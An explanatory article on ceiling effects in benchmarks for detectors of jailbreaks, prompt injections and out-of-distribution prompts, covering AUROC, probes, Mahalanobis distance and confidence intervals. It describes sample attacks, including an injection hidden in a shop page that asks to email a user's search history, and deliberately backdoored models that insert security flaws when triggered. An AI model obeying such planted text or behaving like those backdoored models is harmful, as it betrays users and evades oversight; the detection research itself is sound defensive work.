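# Ceiling effects in benchmarks for detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution prompts

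## Prompt detection, its scores, and what a ceiling effect is

A prompt detector is a program that scores each text sent to a language model and flags the text when its score passes a set limit. Companies run detectors because some people get around safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts already labeled as attacks or harmless requests. Quite simple detectors come close to a perfect score on many of these benchmarks. A test has a ceiling effect, a term long used in psychology, when scores cluster so near the maximum that the test doesn't distinguish good performers from better ones.

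### Where a detector sits

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey the "guardrails" that developers put around language models and sort them by when they act. Some inspect the user's text before the model receives it, some work while the model is processing it, and some check the finished answer. When a guardrail blocks something, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's reply. Prompt detection means screening inputs before or while the model processes them, and does not include checking answers.

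A detector that runs before the model reads the prompt can use only the prompt's text. It may be a list of rules, a small classifier or a second language model instructed to judge the request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study of requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that checking every request with a comparably capable model could double the running cost. Their alternative is a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes. If the probe's score passes a set threshold, the system can step in before the model answers. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

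Reading a model's internals has its own drawbacks. A probe cannot screen a prompt until the model has started processing it, and companies that rent a closed model cannot use one, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes in arguing for standalone filters. A probe is also specific to one version of one model, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines what happens to it when the developer updates that model.

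### What the detector is supposed to catch

Benchmarks often mix three targets under a single label such as "malicious".

A harmful request openly asks for something the model should refuse. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which pools 18 public datasets of prompts, gives the example of an undisguised request for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally.

An adversarial prompt is written to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is meant to get past the model's safety training. In another of Fomin's examples, the jailbreak has the model imagine two chatbots, one of which wants to learn step by step how to make botulinum toxin. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads for a user. In one test case, the user asks an assistant to look up a laptop in an online shop, and the product description contains a request to email the user's search history to an outside address.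 Fomin also counts extraction attacks, which are meant to obtain information the system should keep hidden.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt is one unlike the data the detector was fitted on, whether or not it is hostile. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use a safety classifier to judge whether a conversation looks safe and an OOD detector to measure whether it looks like the training data. They include 500 harmless conversations, machine-translated into Swahili, to see how often an OOD detector flags conversations that are merely unfamiliar. The same prompts would stop being OOD if a developer added Swahili conversations to the training data, which is how Feng and colleagues suggest handling harmless but unusual prompts.

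The laptop example shows the reverse case, a hostile prompt that looks ordinary. The planted sentence politely asks for a search history to be fetched and emailed to someone for analysis. It would be a normal request if the user had typed it, but it is an attack because it came from the shop's page. Kramár and colleagues found a similar difficulty in cybersecurity, where requests for help with attacks closely resemble the requests that people defending computer systems make every day.

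A high score on a mixed benchmark doesn't show whether a detector can recognize adversarial prompts or only unusual ones. An OOD detector may catch jailbreaks because those in the collection happen to be oddly written. The same detector would flag harmless conversations in Swahili and miss a politely worded prompt injection.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers based on the earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's activations. A single number in a vector rarely has a meaning that a person could name, but prompts with something in common tend to get similar vectors. Each prompt can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the detector's task is to find the region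 that attacks occupy.

In his main experiments, Fomin takes one vector per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The vector comes from the last of the model's 32 layers, at the last token of the user's message, when the model has processed the whole message. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model and keep the vectors of all the tokens. Their simplest probe scores each vector and then averages the scores.

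Fomin also tried reading the vector slightly later, at the end of the formatting text that precedes the model's answer. This raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the classifier had not trained on, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of injection attacks. No single layer and position was best on every dataset.

### Thresholds, rates and AUROC

A linear probe computes its scores as a weighted sum of the activations, while other simple detectors measure a distance. Researchers use the same few quantities to judge all detectors. Suppose a detector gives the following scores to four attacks and four benign prompts.

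| Prompt | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak | attack | 0.90 |
| Command hidden in an email | attack | 0.80 |
| Harmful question with a garbled ending | attack | 0.70 |
| Politely worded injection | attack | 0.40 |
| Question about how phishing works | benign | 0.75 |
| Request to debug a web page | benign | 0.30 |
| Request for a slide deck | benign | 0.20 |
| Question about types of wood | benign | 0.10 |

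Someone has to choose a score threshold before the detector can flag prompts. At 0.50, it flags three of the four attacks, so its true-positive rate (TPR) is 3/4, or 75%. It also flags the question about phishing, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 1/4, or 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 means the detector also flags the polite injection, which raises the TPR to 100% without changing the FPR.

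An operator who cannot accept that false alarm has to set the threshold above 0.75. At 0.78 the FPR is zero, but the detector now misses the garbled question as well as the polite injection, and TPR falls to 2/4, or 50%. In practice, people often decide how many false alarms they can accept, then use the benign scores to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues, for example, describe a threshold that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed.

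AUROC does away with the threshold. Pair every attack with every benign prompt and count the pairs in which the attack has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Four attacks and four benign prompts make 16 pairs. The attacks at 0.90 and 0.80 win all four of theirs, while those at 0.70 and 0.40 lose only to the phishing question and win three each:

AUROC = (4 + 4 + 3 + 3) / 16 = 14/16 = 0.875

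AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold is lowered from its highest value. Here, TPR rises to 50% before the first false alarm, stays there until FPR reaches 25%, then rises to 100% and remains there. The area under the curve is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, the same result as before.

A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every benign prompt gets 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank benign prompts above attacks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports results for a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The detector's AUROC is about 0.96 on jailbreaks that dictate how the answer must begin, but about 0.008 on jailbreaks that forbid the usual phrases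 of refusal, where it rated nearly every benign prompt as more suspicious than nearly every attack.

AUROC can be high even when the TPR at a sensible threshold is poor, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports TPR at an FPR of 1%. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), mean AUROC reaches 0.962, but when false alarms are tightly limited, no detector that uses a model's internals catches more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over attack families.

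### Ceiling effects

If a class of fourteen-year-olds takes an exam of twenty single-digit sums, nearly everyone will get full marks, whether they can barely add or are good at algebra. Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, give the standard definition of a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is so easy that a substantial proportion of people get the maximum score and their true abilities can't be determined. What counts as substantial is a matter of convention. *The Harris hip score*, a review of a rating scale for hip patients, accepts at most 15% of patients getting the maximum score. Those patients may still improve, but the scale can't record it.

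A top mark shows only that a person would have scored at least that much on a test without a limit. If b is the highest possible mark and y* is the score the person would have got without the limit, the recorded mark is the smaller of y* and b. Liu and Wang calculate that if true ability follows a bell curve and 20% of people hit the ceiling, the recorded mean is about 0.11 standard deviations too low. The recorded variance shrinks to about 69% of its true value, because people at the ceiling get the same mark even when their abilities differ.

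Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, show how a ceiling effect can hide a real gain. In their data, 96 young adults tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third recalled all 12 the first time, and 42% did the second time. The average rose from 10.74 to 10.92, which was not statistically significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.094). A model that treats a score of 12 as "12 or more" estimated an improvement of 0.38 words, about twice the rise in the average, and this was statistically significant (p = 0.045).

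A ceiling can also make two sets of scores appear to differ on average when they don't. If one set is more spread out, the ceiling cuts off more of its upper end and lowers its average further. In simulations with 100 people, 30% of them at the ceiling, Wang and Li found that the ordinary test gave a false positive 46% of the time, when it should do so about 5% of the time.

A detection benchmark tests the detector. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. By their measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation. The definition also applies to collections of attacks, but the figure does not carry over, because those benchmarks mostly tested abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding.

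AUROC has a particularly hard ceiling because it measures how often an attack scores higher than a benign prompt, regardless of the size of the gap. A detector that gave all four attacks in the table 0.51 and all four benign prompts 0.49 would have an AUROC of 1.0, the same as one that gave them 0.99 and 0.01.

### What a near-perfect score can mean

The most favorable explanation for high scores is that the task is solved. Akhtar and colleagues allow that if a benchmark was a valid test to begin with, saturation means systems can now do what it measures. Liu and Wang likewise distinguish a ceiling effect from a real limit on performance, where the top score is a true value because no higher performance is possible. A detector that had solved its task would keep its score on attacks from new sources and on benign prompts that look alarming.

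Or the test may be too easy. If every attack in a collection ended in machine-made gibberish and every benign prompt were a tidy question, a filter for unreadable text would score close to 1.0. It would catch those attacks, but so would a much better detector, and the benchmark could not measure how much better it was. How much this matters depends on what the test is for, as Darr points out about school assessments in *Hitting the roof*. An easy exam can still identify pupils who cannot add, but it doesn't help in choosing a team for the mathematics olympiad.

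The remaining possibility is that the test rewards the wrong thing. If the correct answer on a multiple-choice exam is always the longest one, a pupil who notices can get full marks without knowing the subject. Fomin found signs of something similar in prompt detection. His linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on, but 0.912 when he held each dataset out of training entirely and tested on that one. He argues that a classifier can do well on the usual test by learning that text laid out like one jailbreak collection is malicious and text laid out like Enron emails is benign. This shortcut stops working when the prompts come from somewhere else, and the usual test cannot show that drop because its prompts all come from the training datasets. A probe that scores 0.912 on new sources has learned a good deal about attacks but has not solved the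 task.

Suppose a linear probe scores 0.99 on a benchmark, and a research group proposes a detector that costs far more to build and run. The new detector can score at most 0.01 higher, so the benchmark can show little about whether it is no better than the probe or much better in ways the prompts don't test. If the benchmark contains a shortcut, the detector may gain that 0.01 only by exploiting the shortcut more thoroughly.

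## How simple detectors work and the scores they reach

Simple detectors differ mostly in the data needed to fit them. Some need examples of attacks, others need only ordinary prompts, and a few work from the text without access to the model's activations.

### Detectors fitted on labeled attacks

Take one layer of the model and one token position, usually the last token of the prompt, and record the activation vector x for every training prompt. The cheapest supervised detector averages the vectors of the attacks, averages the vectors of the benign prompts, and subtracts one average from the other:

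w = μ(attack) − μ(benign)

score(x) = w · x

The dot product w · x multiplies the matching entries of w and x and adds up the results. If attacks average (3, 1) and benign prompts average (1, 1), then w is the difference, (2, 0), and the second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. With real activations, w has thousands of entries, but fitting it still takes two averages and a subtraction.

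This method weighs each number by the gap between the averages. It takes no account of how much that number varies within a group, or of whether two numbers carry the same information. A linear probe learns its weights instead, usually by logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability:

p(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize the total loss, where each attack adds −ln p and each benign prompt adds −ln(1 − p). An attack that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.11, while one that gets p = 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the total.

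Researchers normally add a penalty for large weights, called regularization. The vectors Fomin takes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 4,096 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 prompts perfectly, whatever their labels, barring accidental alignments. Without the penalty, the fit then has no best solution, because doubling all the weights always lowers the loss a little more. A perfect score on the training prompts is no evidence that a probe has learned a real distinction, since it could reach the same score with random labels. The useful scores, such as the 0.996 that Fomin's probe reached, come from prompts kept out of the fitting.

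### Detectors fitted on benign prompts alone

An operator may have plenty of ordinary traffic and no attacks. It is still possible to describe the ordinary traffic and flag whatever lies far from it. The Mahalanobis distance does this with two quantities, the mean μ of the benign vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together:

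D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, use an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Rotate the axes until they line up with the directions in which the benign data varies independently, known as its principal components. Let yᵢ be the prompt's offset from the mean along direction i, and λᵢ the variance of the benign data along it. Then:

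D²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

An offset counts for little in a direction where benign prompts vary a lot and for a great deal where they hardly vary.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The benign prompts average (0, 0), each number has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, so the two tend to rise and fall together. The variance is then 9 along the diagonal where the numbers are equal and 1 along the diagonal that crosses it. Two new prompts arrive:

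| Prompt | Position | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 18/9 = 2 |
| B | (2, −2) | √8 ≈ 2.83 | 8/1 = 8 |

A is more unusual than B by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but B is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. Each of B's numbers is less than one standard deviation from the mean, but the first is high and the second is low, which is a rare combination among benign prompts. When Podolskiy and colleagues compared the two distances on real requests, Euclidean distance did far worse.

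Dividing by the variances causes problems when there are too few prompts. A sample of N prompts has nonzero variance in at most N − 1 directions. With 1,000 benign prompts and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have a measured variance of zero, so Σ has no inverse. A measured variance that is too small but not zero causes a subtler problem. If the researcher in the example had only a handful of benign prompts, they might measure a variance of 0.01 across the diagonal when the true value is 1. A harmless prompt at (0.5, −0.5) would then get a squared distance of 0.5/0.01 = 50, far above A's 2, instead of the correct 0.5.

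The usual fix is to regularize the covariance by replacing Σ with Σ + εI, which adds a constant ε to the variance in every direction. With ε = 1, the harmless prompt's score drops back to about 0.5 and A's score is 1.8. Another option is to discard the directions with no variance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, did this for a related score because their datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions.

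Both repairs can lose useful signal. As ε grows, all directions count more equally, and the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance. Podolskiy and colleagues trained a model to recognize 150 types of request and found that unfamiliar requests stood out mainly in the directions where familiar ones varied least. Heavy regularization gives those directions less weight. Two papers that both report "Mahalanobis distance" may therefore describe rather different detectors.

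A single mean is a poor description of benign traffic that falls into several groups. If half the prompts are about cooking and half about code, the mean lies somewhere between the two, where there may be no prompts at all. With labels for the groups, a researcher can measure the distance to the nearest group mean. Nearest-neighbor distance needs neither labels nor a covariance matrix. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, scale every vector to length 1, store the benign ones, and score a new prompt by its distance to the k-th closest:

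score(x) = ‖z − z_k‖

Here z is the scaled vector of the new prompt, and z_k is the scaled vector of its k-th nearest neighbor. (They put a minus sign in front, so a high value means "familiar".) The drawback is that the detector has to keep the stored vectors and search them for every prompt.

### Detectors that use only the text

Perplexity needs a language model but no attacks. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

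perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. If each token in a string of machine-made gibberish has a probability of about 1/1,000, the string's perplexity is about 1,000. Because the formula averages over the whole prompt, long ordinary text can hide a short strange passage. For example, ninety tokens at 1/10 followed by ten at 1/10,000 have a perplexity of only about 20, compared with 10 for the first ninety alone.

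The other common text baseline counts words. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a prompt by ln(N/n), where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. If 900 of 1,000 prompts contain "the" and 20 contain "ignore", a single "the" scores 0.11 and a single "ignore" scores 3.91. Each prompt becomes a vector with one entry per word, and logistic regression learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each entry. This method ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If it scores close to an activation probe on some benchmark, vocabulary alone is nearly enough to tell that benchmark's attacks from its benign prompts.

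### Why two collections of text separate so easily

The coin-toss argument explains perfect scores on training prompts, but high scores on new prompts need another explanation. Much of it is that small differences add up. Suppose two collections of text differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of k independent directions, with bell-shaped variation. A detector that weighs these directions equally has

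AUROC = Φ(0.1 × √k / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One direction gives 0.53, barely better than guessing. A hundred give 0.76 and a thousand give 0.99. Real activations fall short of this ideal, since their directions overlap and the researcher must estimate the weights from limited data. But real collections often differ by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

A model learns the directions during pretraining. Predicting a next or missing word requires it to distinguish kinds of text, because a film review continues differently from a legal notice. Uppaal and colleagues measured the effect in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They computed the mean vector for each of twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. The means were about 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lay about 4 degrees from the mean of its own topic. In the pretrained model,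 the whole collection formed one tight cluster, separate from the clusters formed by other datasets. Training the model to classify the topics pushed their means about 90 degrees apart.

The same geometry makes shortcuts easy to learn, because a probe can add up small differences between two sources of prompts as easily as it can add up signs that a prompt is hostile.

### Near-perfect scores on unfamiliar text

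Researchers were getting very high scores from simple distances before jailbreaks became a subject of study. Podolskiy and colleagues worked on assistants that handle a fixed list of requests and should decline everything else. They trained RoBERTa to sort the supported requests into their types, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from a new request to the nearest type. For comparison they ran a classifier on word counts, which flagged a request when it was unsure of the type. They also ran a likelihood ratio, a relative of perplexity that compares two language models, one trained on the supported requests and the other on copies of them with random noise added. The AUROCs, averaged over ten runs, were:

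| Dataset | Word counts | Likelihood ratio | RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.984 |
| ROSTD | 0.942 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.924 | 0.835 | 0.976 |

A detector that uses only word counts scores above 0.91 on all three datasets. The requests that the best detector got wrong tended to be similar to supported ones. For example, one assistant could send text messages, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's messages. Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 were due to wrong labels. The dataset labeled a question about today's weather as unsupported, although weather was on the supported list, so a detector would lose points for correctly accepting it.

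Uppaal and colleagues skipped the training step and used RoBERTa unchanged. They fitted the distances on one dataset and tested whether the detector could identify texts from another. With both Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance, the AUROC was 1.000 on six of eight dataset pairs and between 0.967 and 0.996 on the other two. With distances fitted on the newsgroup posts and tested against RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, the detector could accept 95% of the posts without accepting any RTE items. When RoBERTa was first trained with the best of the methods they compared, the detector accepted 24.8% of the RTE items.

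These pairs were easy, though. A person could tell at a glance most newsgroup posts from image captions or one-line requests to an assistant. Uppaal and colleagues built a harder test from a single collection of news items, treating some subject categories as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The untrained model's AUROC fell to 0.816 with nearest-neighbor distance and to 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance, which is close to guessing. Training on the familiar categories raised the scores to about 0.92 and 0.88.

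So training hurt detection when the unfamiliar text came from another source and helped when it came from the same one. That probably also explains why Podolskiy and colleagues found training essential. Their unfamiliar requests were short messages to an assistant, much like the familiar ones, and a model that had only learned to recognize the kind of text would have struggled to tell them apart. A near-perfect score from an untrained model and a simple distance is good evidence that two sources differ, but weak evidence that the detector would flag a new kind of request from a familiar source, which is closer to what an operator needs.

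### What labeled examples add

An early application to harmful prompts gave a much weaker score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had one set of conversations in which people sought help from a model and another in which they tried to draw out harmful behavior. They fitted a detector on only the first set and tested whether it could identify the second.

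Their score was a variant of Mahalanobis distance: the ordinary squared distance minus the squared distance calculated without covariances between numbers. In the two-dimensional example, this gives 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 for prompt A and 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 for prompt B, so the variant gives unusual combinations even more weight. The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. The variant may not generalize well, since Johnston and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain distance in preliminary tests on other data.

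Bai and colleagues then showed the detector ten harmful prompts, which raised the large model's AUROC to 0.94. With the same ten prompts, a model with 13 million parameters, about 4,000 times smaller, reached 0.86, roughly matching the large model without them.

It makes little sense to rank a supervised probe against a benign-only detector by score alone, because the probe was trained on examples of what it has to detect. If the probe scores 0.99 and a benign-only Mahalanobis detector scores 0.95, the gap may come from those examples rather than from better use of the activations. The probe may also miss attacks unlike those examples. Bai and colleagues accepted the lower score partly because their method did not depend on the particular harmful content they had.

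A detector based on Mahalanobis distance can be fitted to benign prompts alone, but the one in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also used jailbreaks. The researchers first trained their model, a version of GPT-2, with 17,176 jailbreak prompts, using an extra objective that pushed jailbreaks away from ordinary prompts. They then measured each prompt's distance to the nearer of two means, one for safe requests and one for plainly worded unsafe requests, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances. Across ten types of jailbreak, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

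Those figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary test prompts, rather than the 1% the threshold would suggest. Prompts used to fit the model, the mean and the covariance tend to lie closer to the mean than new prompts do, so a threshold set on them is too low. The test also counted plainly worded harmful requests as ordinary, and its jailbreaks included text written in Base64, written in Zulu or wrapped in computer programs. Yang and colleagues had kept only prompts shorter than 100 characters for the ordinary training data. Much of what their distance picked up may have been unusual format or length, which helps to detect those ten jailbreaks but could fail on a short one in plain English.

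### Probes for models with a hidden trigger

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic obtained the best-known near-perfect result for a difference of means, testing it on models they had sabotaged. These models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The detector had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave.

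The smallest training set consisted of two texts in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the final token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They projected the activations of test prompts onto the resulting direction. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither training text mentioned code or a year.

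The researchers doubted this result and ran controls. In the same company's Claude 2, which had not been sabotaged, the direction did not separate the two kinds of prompts. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Directions derived from pairs built on questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to being helpful or dangerous, reached as high as 98.7%. Further analysis showed that, in the middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would set off the bad behavior, so a detector could work without a carefully chosen direction.

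The researchers cautioned that the difference may stand out so clearly because of how they inserted the hidden behavior, and that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might show nothing similar. The high score holds for these models, and the controls show that the method doesn't find such a pattern in every model, but they can't show that the pattern would exist in a model that had not been deliberately sabotaged.

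Later work gives some reason for caution about these scores. Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name such as Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. A probe inspired by Anthropic's, but fitted on common misconceptions and correct statements, separated the two cases much less well. Mahalanobis distance scored well on an earlier version of the data with only the two names, but its scores fell on many tasks, sometimes steeply, when Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names of each kind and tested the detector on names that had not been used to fit it. It had probably succeeded earlier in part by recognizing the word "Alice". With Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC was below 0.8 on every task except arithmetic. Tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others, which suggests that the choice of task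 affected the score more than the choice of method.

### Injection detection at the ceiling

The current example of a detection task with no room left at the top is prompt injection as Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, test it. Their detector is a linear probe, but its inputs are attention weights instead of raw activations. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens read so far and draws more information from the tokens with more weight. For each head, at the last token of the input, the researchers add up the weight on the developer's instructions and the weight on the material to be processed, then compute

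ρ = instruction weight / (instruction weight + data weight)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. An instruction planted in the data tends to pull attention toward it and lower ρ in certain heads. Logistic regression then learns from labeled examples which heads to use, with a form of regularization that sets most weights to exactly zero. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, only about ten heads survive.

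The probe's AUROC, averaged over tasks such as translation and summarization, was 1.000 on all six models in the study. To check whether it had only memorized the wording of the attacks, Qin and colleagues trained one probe on each of six attack types and tested each probe on all six. All 36 combinations scored 1.000 in each of four settings. In another test, on a single task, 100 training examples were enough to reach an AUROC of about 1.0. Qin and colleagues call AUROC "saturated" here and the detection task "essentially trivial" for their method.

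The transfer test is good evidence that the probe didn't just memorize the wording of attacks, but only the style of attack was new, since the task and the developer's instructions stayed the same within each setting. The probe was also given the positions of the instructions and the data, which off-the-shelf text classifiers lacked. Two such classifiers averaged 0.921 and 0.950, and a language model prompted to act as a detector averaged 0.985. The gaps between these scores and the probe's don't separate the benefit of using attention from the benefit of having those positions.

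The benchmark no longer distinguishes between methods that use attention. An older detector, Attention Tracker, also averaged 1.000 on every model. Qin and colleagues tried six formulas for the input on one task, including the instruction weight alone and the data weight alone, and all six scored 1.000 at detecting an injection. They chose ρ because it is bounded and easy to interpret, then studied the harder question of whether the model will obey the injection.

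## What scores near the maximum can and cannot show

The six formulas that scored 1.000 in Qin and colleagues' evaluation may still separate attacks from benign prompts by very different margins. With a simple model of the scores, we can calculate how large a difference can disappear near the top of the scale.

### How AUROC compresses large differences

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve for benign prompts and another bell curve of the same width for attacks. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Now draw one attack and one benign prompt at random. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with mean d and variance 2, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. The attack has the higher score whenever this difference is above zero, so

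AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

The earlier formula for many small differences is the special case d = 0.1 × √k.

For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average, since 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The TPR is then Φ(d − 2.33).

| AUROC | Separation d | TPR at 1% FPR | Attacks missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 168 |
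| 0.999 | 4.37 | 98% | 20 |

AUROC rises by 0.009 between the last two rows, while the number of missed attacks falls by a factor of eight. The same increase in separation raises AUROC less as AUROC approaches its maximum. Increasing the distance between the averages from 0 to 1 standard deviation raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises AUROC only from 0.9977 to 0.9998.

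Real scores rarely follow two bell curves of equal width, so the table isn't a reliable way to convert one measured number into another. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.98 but catch very different shares of attacks at an FPR of 1%. The first scores 2% of benign prompts above every attack and ranks everything else correctly. It catches no attacks, because any threshold low enough to catch one would also flag those benign prompts and push the FPR to at least 2%. The second scores 2% of attacks below every benign prompt and ranks everything else correctly, so it catches 98% of attacks.

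These two detectors have the same AUROC because it averages over all thresholds. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes a weighted AUROC for testing detectors of machine-written text, in which the weight halves with every five-percentage-point increase in FPR. On this measure, the second detector still scores 0.98, but the first drops to about 0.76. A later section covers how much AUROC and TPR differ in measured results.

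### How much a score could change with other prompts

A benchmark is a sample of the prompts that people might have written, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The usual estimate of that variation for AUROC is the Hanley–McNeil formula. With A for the AUROC, n₁ attacks and n₂ benign prompts,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ is the probability that two random attacks both outscore the same benign prompt, which the formula approximates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one attack outscores two random benign prompts, approximated as 2A²/(1 + A).

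For an AUROC of 0.995 on 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts, A² is 0.990025, Q₁ is 0.990050 and Q₂ is 0.992506. The three terms in the brackets are 0.005, 0.012 and 1.238. Dividing their sum, 1.255, by 250,000 gives an SE² of 0.0000050, so the standard error is about 0.0022. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.991 to 0.999. The interval is narrow, but in the bell-curve model its two ends correspond to detectors that catch 84% and 99% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

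The formula breaks down when the measured AUROC is exactly 1. Every term is then zero, and so is the standard error, as if a perfect score on ten prompts were as certain as one on ten thousand. A better approach is to ask how bad the detector could be and still make no mistakes on the test. If it misses a share p of all attacks, it catches n random attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

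n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test finds no errors in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A detector with no misses in 300 attacks could therefore still miss about 1% of attacks, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a miss. Similarly, a detector with no false alarms on 500 benign prompts could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%, which is 6,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million benign prompts a day.

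Both calculations assume that each prompt is an independent draw, but benchmark builders often produce prompts in batches. If 300 attacks are ten templates with thirty small variations each, and a detector tends to catch all of a template's variations or none, the test contains closer to ten independent attacks. Zero misses in ten is still consistent with a miss rate of 26%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined the 5,000 records used to test their detector and found that 65.6% were texts placed in one of five fixed wrappers. They traced nearly all the derived records to the originals and calculated intervals that account for similarities between related records.

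Scoring the best of many variants on the same items used to choose it also inflates the result. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested a commercial model that gives probabilities as answers to questions about a conversation, and tried 15 to 40 ways of questioning it on each benchmark. When they chose the best specific question on half the items and scored it on the other half, it beat a generic question by a median of 0.006 AUROC, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Choosing and scoring on the same items would have overstated the gain by 0.008. Luck can easily produce an apparent gain of that size, and near the ceiling it can equal all the remaining room for improvement.

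### Comparing two detectors on the same prompts

One way to compare two scores is to treat them as if they came from separate tests. Akhtar and colleagues do this in their measure of saturation, where they compare the best system on a leaderboard with the fifth best:

SE of the difference = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n]

If two systems answer 99% and 98% of 1,000 items correctly, the standard error of the difference is 0.0054. The gap of 0.01 is 1.84 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate their analysis. The same gap is then only 0.33 standard errors, and the benchmark moves from "low" to "high" on their scale of saturation. They report that this choice hardly changes how benchmarks rank by saturation, but only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category under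 both versions. Whether a benchmark is called saturated therefore depends a good deal on how the number of items enters the calculation.

Researchers nearly always run competing detectors on the same prompts. This allows a more sensitive comparison because much of the luck in a test comes from whether it happens to include hard prompts, and that luck affects both detectors.

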